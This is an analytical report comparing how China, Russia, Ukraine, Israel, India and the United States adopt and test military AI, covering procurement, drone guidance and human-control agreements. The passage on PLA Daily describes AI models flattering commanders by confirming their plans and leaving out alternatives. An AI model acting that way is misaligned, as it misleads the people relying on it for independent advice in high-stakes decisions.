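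China also hopes that AI will make up for its lack of combat experience, as it has not fought a major war since 1979. According to FPRI (2025), an American think tank, it has turned to realistic wargames and predictive models as a substitute. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* adds that better simulations would train soldiers and produce data for a future "command brain", which Chinese researchers consider a distant goal. But if a simulator's assumptions are wrong, the officers and software trained on it will learn those errors. For example, it might wrongly assume that American ships will retreat once they lose their satellites.

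### What the PLA is buying

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from Chinese companies. One unit wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to choose targets, detect American ships and submarines, or predict social unrest from news and social media.

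Many requests gave the supplier only three to six months to finish. Most had small budgets, and none was for a major weapon system, so Probasco and colleagues think that the PLA was mainly experimenting. A short deadline is therefore ambiguous evidence of risk-taking. Building a prototype in four months is fairly safe if the PLA tests it and discards it when it fails, but dangerous if a unit starts using it because it looked good in a demonstration. The requests do not show which happened, how well any system worked or whether the PLA adopted it.

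The choice of suppliers is ambiguous too. Many requests required a company to have operated for at least three years, which should keep out some unreliable newcomers. But the PLA has also asked for models from DeepSeek, which was less than three years old at the time. CSET counted 2,857 AI contract awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years, an average of fewer than two each. Using so many suppliers gives the PLA access to good civilian technology, but many of them will have had little time to learn how soldiers use their products, which Ding considers a common cause of software accidents.

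The requests from 2025 show how quickly the PLA took up language models. In January of that year, DeepSeek released the model that made it famous. By March, the PLA was using the company's models in non-combat jobs and exploring combat uses, according to FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). Recorded Future (2025), a threat analysis company, thought the PLA was probably also using them for intelligence work. Starting with office work and analysis is consistent with caution, but products that are easy to install also tend to go to offices first.

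More ambitious requests followed. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several:

- In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a training system for cyber operations that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack".
- In August 2025, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.
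- A further request was for DeepSeek software to command a group of uncrewed vehicles.

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, found dozens of procurement documents within six months of 2025 that called for DeepSeek-based tools. Reuters reported in Calcalist, an Israeli newspaper, that it had seen a dozen such tenders that year. Both counts cover only public documents, and McFaul and Bresnick caution that these cannot show how widely the PLA uses AI. NBR also considers it impossible to measure how far AI has spread through Chinese forces.

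### What Chinese military writers fear

The PLA's newspaper has expressed more concern about AI than the PLA's procurement would suggest. In June 2026, *PLA Daily* called the tendency of AI models to agree with their users a "severe threat" to military decisions, according to *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). The newspaper argued that a model trained on human approval may confirm what a commander already believes and leave out alternatives. A general who favours an attack could ask whether it will succeed, receive a list of reasons why it will, and mistake this for independent advice.

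*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 of the newspaper's earlier articles. The articles predicted great advantages from AI, but also acknowledged that systems could malfunction, learn from biased data or be deceived by an enemy.

Chinese defence experts whose arguments CSET analysed had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in war. They also thought that the PLA had poor military data and inadequate standards, testing and evaluation. These admissions are more convincing than general statements about responsibility because they make China look unprepared. However, experts who work on testing may exaggerate its weaknesses to get more funding.

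Chinese writers disagree about how much AI can do. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) cites Wang Ronghui, a well-known PLA scholar, who thinks that working with machines makes forces more efficient but that winning still depends on human initiative and creativity. The Indian institute is itself concerned that junior soldiers in a real conflict might rely on language models far more than their manuals allow. A military with cautious rules could then be careless in practice, without any senior officer having decided to take the risk.

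The most systematic study of these writings is Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). Lim searched for particular phrases in about 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles on AI, command or party control, published between January 2018 and June 2026.

| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentisation or uncrewed systems | 967 | 2,513 |
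| State that a human commander keeps the final decision | 45 | 153 |
| Link AI to the quality of data | 9 | 77 |

The newspaper kept insisting on a human commander as enthusiasm for AI grew. The number of articles that did so more than tripled, but coverage of AI grew almost as fast, so their share rose only from about 5% to 6%. Concern about data grew much faster. Some articles warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets, or perform poorly in war despite scoring well in evaluations.

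### The Party's need for control

The Chinese Communist Party has reasons both to want military AI and to distrust it. Its leaders worry that many PLA officers make poor decisions, and Probasco and colleagues think this makes software that advises commanders particularly attractive to the party. But the party also insists on controlling its army, so it may not want a machine to make decisions its leaders cannot predict.

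A purge has strengthened the first motive. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the military's joint staff. President Xi Jinping chairs the commission, the Party's highest military body, and five of the six other members he appointed in 2022 are now gone. The sixth has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders.

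In Lim's interpretation, Xi is removing commanders he distrusts and hoping machines will make up for the loss. *PLA Daily* has never endorsed that idea. It argues that only a person can take responsibility for war, and it frames this argument around commanders and battlefields over 20 times as often as around party control. The argument also protects officers' positions, so it may not be purely about safety.

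The purge could also make the software worse. Frightened officers have a reason to hide problems from their superiors. Suppose a brigade has 40 serious problems and each of four levels of command omits a fifth of the problems it knows about. The top commanders would hear of only about 16. Software trained on those reports would overestimate the brigade's readiness. It might wrongly predict that an attack would succeed, which could lead to a war even if the software worked as designed.

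The danger from false reports depends on where a system gets its data. Lim points out that they would do little harm to software for tracking submarines, which learns mainly from sensors. They are a much greater danger to software that advises leaders on whether their forces are ready for war.

China's leaders know that false reporting is a problem. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 forbid "fabricated training results". But Lim found no article that linked the pressure to lie to the quality of data for military AI. Perhaps nobody has noticed the link, or nobody is allowed to print it because the purge is Xi's own policy. Either way, officers cannot discuss the problem in the newspaper where the PLA debates its methods.

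### How far to trust the published caution

*PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission and publishes only approved articles. Its articles therefore show what the PLA's leadership is willing to endorse, but not what officers believe or do. Lim also counts phrases without assessing how seriously each author meant them.

China has diplomatic reasons to appear careful, too. It has submitted papers to the United Nations calling for human control of military AI, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Calls for restraint can also help a country that is behind if they persuade the country ahead to slow down. The technical articles about skewed training data are more credible because they are written in Chinese, mainly for officers, and would do little for China's reputation abroad.

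Even sincere caution may have little effect on what units do. The Pentagon had responsible AI principles for years while most of the posts in the office overseeing them were vacant. China's principles could be just as weakly enforced, and no Chinese equivalent of the GAO publishes audits that would reveal it.

The signs of haste come from orders with deadlines, so they are closer to actual behaviour than the published warnings are, but they mostly concern experiments. The PLA may be trying out AI quickly but relying on it in combat more slowly, or it may be publishing warnings and ignoring them. The evidence fits both explanations equally well. The American evidence is more direct, because Hegseth ordered officials in a memorandum to accept risk, and no comparable Chinese order is public.

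### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Peru and agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy promise for both countries, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide. The agreement does not cover software that warns of an attack or advises a leader how to respond.

Progress since then has been uneven. After a summit in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* came out. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum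 on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

Such a channel could be very useful after an accident. If a drone sank a coastguard ship by mistake, the government operating the drone could call within minutes to say that the software had failed. The other government might not believe this, but without a call it would have even less reason to wait before responding.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, quotes two versions of the agreement. One is that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that "no major military operation should be launched without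 a human being involved".

The first version would apply even to a single drone choosing a single truck, while the second would allow thousands of such choices once a person had approved the operation. Neither version defines what counts as involvement. The American air campaign against Iran would have satisfied the second version because people made the final decisions, even if analysts had only seconds to check each target.

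Bessent also gave this account in an interview, not in a published text. After the September summit, by contrast, China published a numbered list of results (China Military, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

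Such a loose promise could still influence what leaders do, especially if both repeat it. But it is very weak evidence that either military has become more careful. Nobody can check whether a state has broken a rule this vague, and inspecting a drone would not necessarily show how much its software can do without human control.

### How AI guidance works in Ukraine's war

Russia and Ukraine use military AI in combat. Each produces millions of uncrewed systems a year, according to Steckler. Most are small attack drones, and AI guidance mainly keeps them on course when jamming cuts the pilot's connection. The pilot selects a target on a screen, and the software follows its image until the drone hits it.

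Some Ukrainian companies have added automatic target recognition, in which software finds and classifies possible targets. This is a bigger step because the software can then misidentify a target as well as misjudge its location. All the uncrewed systems Steckler describes still need at least one human pilot. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone company, called reports about drone swarms "overstated".

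The idea is decades old, and American missiles used versions of it long before modern AI, but the technology is now cheaper. The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for about $300 per drone. Steckler cites a March 2025 estimate that AI assistance raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, which is close to what Joshi had heard from developers. The strikes are still not very precise.

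A higher success rate does not by itself mean more mistakes per successful attack. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, and 2% of those that hit something hit the wrong target.

| | Drones that hit something | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI guidance (15% get through) | 150 | 3 |
| With AI guidance (75% get through) | 750 | 15 |

The guided drones hit five times as many wrong targets, but the army would have needed 5,000 unguided drones to get the same 750 hits, and those would also have hit 15 wrong targets. AI guidance makes each hit more dangerous to bystanders only if the software chooses or follows targets less accurately than pilots do. It makes the war as a whole more dangerous to them if needing fewer drones per hit leads the army to attack more often.

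### Testing at the front

Ukraine has greatly shortened the time between writing software and using it in battle. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors for commanders. Its developers updated it while units were using it in combat, delivering changes in days instead of months, and added automated target recognition this way. American companies have also tested their drones in Ukraine, and some succeeded only after their early models failed.

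Battlefield testing finds problems that a laboratory would miss. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform about 30% worse on the small computers that drones can carry than their laboratory versions do. The Russian and Ukrainian armies also use inflatable decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that hide heat. A test without these would make the software look much better than it is.

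But rare mistakes are hard to detect at the front. A drone destroys itself when it hits, and if jamming has cut the connection, its pilot may never see what it struck. A unit can count how many drones it sent and how many enemy vehicles burned, but it will find it much harder to learn that, say, one drone in 500 followed an ambulance. Developers who receive only these counts will make the software better at hitting things, but not necessarily at avoiding the wrong targets.

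Long tests also carry a risk in wartime that they don't in peacetime. If the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a system that spends ten months in trials may be useless when it arrives. Ukraine's haste is therefore not entirely a choice to accept more risk, since a more thoroughly tested drone might fail more often at the front.

In August 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that AI was in use almost everywhere but that "it can make mistakes". Ukraine has also reversed some shortcuts. Soldiers began coordinating attacks through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient, but in September 2024 the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russia could use it to track movements and aim missiles. Kreps warns that using public AI services in the field could create the same risk.

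Russia's testing is even harder to assess. Its drones have carried American-designed Nvidia processors. Russia gets these through unofficial suppliers, so its engineers cannot count on the manufacturer's help if something goes wrong. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 drones, a heavy stealth aircraft, over Ukrainian-held territory, apparently after its operators lost control of it. Russia has not explained the failure, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

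That incident is unusual because the wreck fell where Ukrainians could photograph it. Neither government publishes a count of AI-guided drones that hit their own troops or civilians. When a drone hits the wrong target, investigators may not be able to tell whether the pilot chose it or the software shifted to it after the connection failed.

### Is it rank, threat or war?

Ukraine is not trying to overtake a leading power, so the simplest challenger argument does not explain why it has hurried to adopt military AI. Its haste is evidence that danger, in this case the loss of independence, can lead a country to take risks even if it has no ambition to lead. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so its case cannot be used to test Horowitz's narrower claim about second-strike capability.

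But the case does not show whether danger or weakness drives Ukraine's risk-taking, because Ukraine is also smaller than Russia and has fewer soldiers. It may be gambling because the cautious option looks like losing slowly. In the race models, Ukraine counts as being behind a rival it strongly dislikes, whatever either country's rank in the world. Ukraine is therefore better evidence against the idea that rank explains risk-taking than against the challenger argument's logic that countries gamble when they are behind.

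Russia has adopted AI guidance, as Ukraine has, even though it began the war and could withdraw its troops without ceasing to exist as a state. Its leaders, however, may see defeat as a threat to their own survival. One explanation for the adoption is that Russia is a challenger to the United States. A simpler one is that any army under fire will use what works, and that each side must respond to the other's improvements.

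Taiwan and the Baltic countries, which are not at war but each have a much stronger neighbour that might attack them, would better show whether a threat alone makes states careless. If it does, they should also be fielding AI weapons before they have finished testing them. If they finish testing first, the pressure of an actual war is probably the main reason Ukraine does not.

Ukraine has also accepted risks of escalation. In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, it used small drones hidden in trucks to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. Kreps writes that the AI-assisted coordination of these drones went from prototype to use within one campaign. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons, so the attack could have made Russian leaders fear for part of their nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine attacked deliberately, and might have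 done so with ordinary remote control.

### Israel and India

Israel is the strongest military power in its region but also believes that its enemies threaten its existence. Its strength does not seem to have made it slow or careful in adopting AI targeting. Its Gospel and Lavender systems recommended targets in Gaza on a scale that Kreps calls unprecedented. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target that Lavender suggested, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts check targets independently.

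If the officers were right, their superiors knowingly accepted a high error rate, which is a clearer case of willingness to take risks than an unnoticed software fault. It fits the argument that threat drives risk-taking better than the argument that rank does. But the war began with the deadliest attack in Israel's history, and anger or a wish for revenge could have led them to accept the risk just as fear could. The risk also fell mainly on Palestinians, not on the state that chose to take it.

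India's Akashteer network uses AI to combine information for air defence. According to Kreps, India fielded it in 2024 before fully writing the procedures for using it. India is stronger than Pakistan and weaker than China, and it has fought both, so its rank doesn't clearly predict how much risk it would take. The threat from these two nuclear-armed neighbours or an ordinary wish to modernise could explain the hurry.

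Fielding Akashteer early may have been the safer choice. In February 2019, during a clash with Pakistan, Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing the six people on board. A network that gives every unit the same picture of the sky could prevent such a mistake. But it could also spread a wrong identification to every unit at once, which is when written procedures are most useful.

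### Comparing the countries

The public evidence allows only a rough comparison.

| Country and position | Stated policy | Testing | Pace | Known accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: incumbent | Speed outweighs the risks of imperfect AI, with "appropriate" human judgment over force | Field tests required by law, but the central testing office lost nearly 74% of its staff | New commercial models due within 30 days, drones much slower | Several with older software; AI's role in the Minab strike disputed |
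| China: challenger | Human commanders keep the final decision | Chinese experts consider it too weak | Many orders due in three to six months, actual use unclear | None public |
| Russia: challenger, at war | Opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons | Little public information | Wartime | Loss of an S-70 drone, cause unknown |
| Ukraine: not a challenger, survival at stake | Wide use, with pilots still involved | Partly in combat | Some updates within days | No public count |
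| Israel: regional leader under threat | Analysts check targets | Results not public | Very large-scale use in Gaza | Officers reported frequent misidentification, which the military disputes |
| India: between a weaker and a stronger rival | Guidelines for trustworthy AI | Results not public | Akashteer fielded before its procedures were complete | None public for Akashteer |

The United States is the incumbent, but its stated policy accepts more risk than China's, contrary to the challenger argument. The pace of adoption is more closely related to whether a country is at war. Russia, Ukraine and Israel have all used AI heavily while fighting, and the United States used it on the largest scale once it was at war with Iran. China, which is at peace, appears to be mostly experimenting.

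The table cannot be used to rank the countries by failure rate, because that would require knowing how many AI systems each country uses, how long it uses them and how often they fail. No government publishes all three. The countries also use AI for different jobs, and a drone missing a truck is not comparable to a targeting system recommending a strike on a school.

The absence of known Chinese accidents is particularly weak evidence of safety. China has not used these systems in a war, and it would probably keep a peacetime failure secret. Satellite images showed cranes around China's sunken submarine, but they would not reveal a fault in targeting software.
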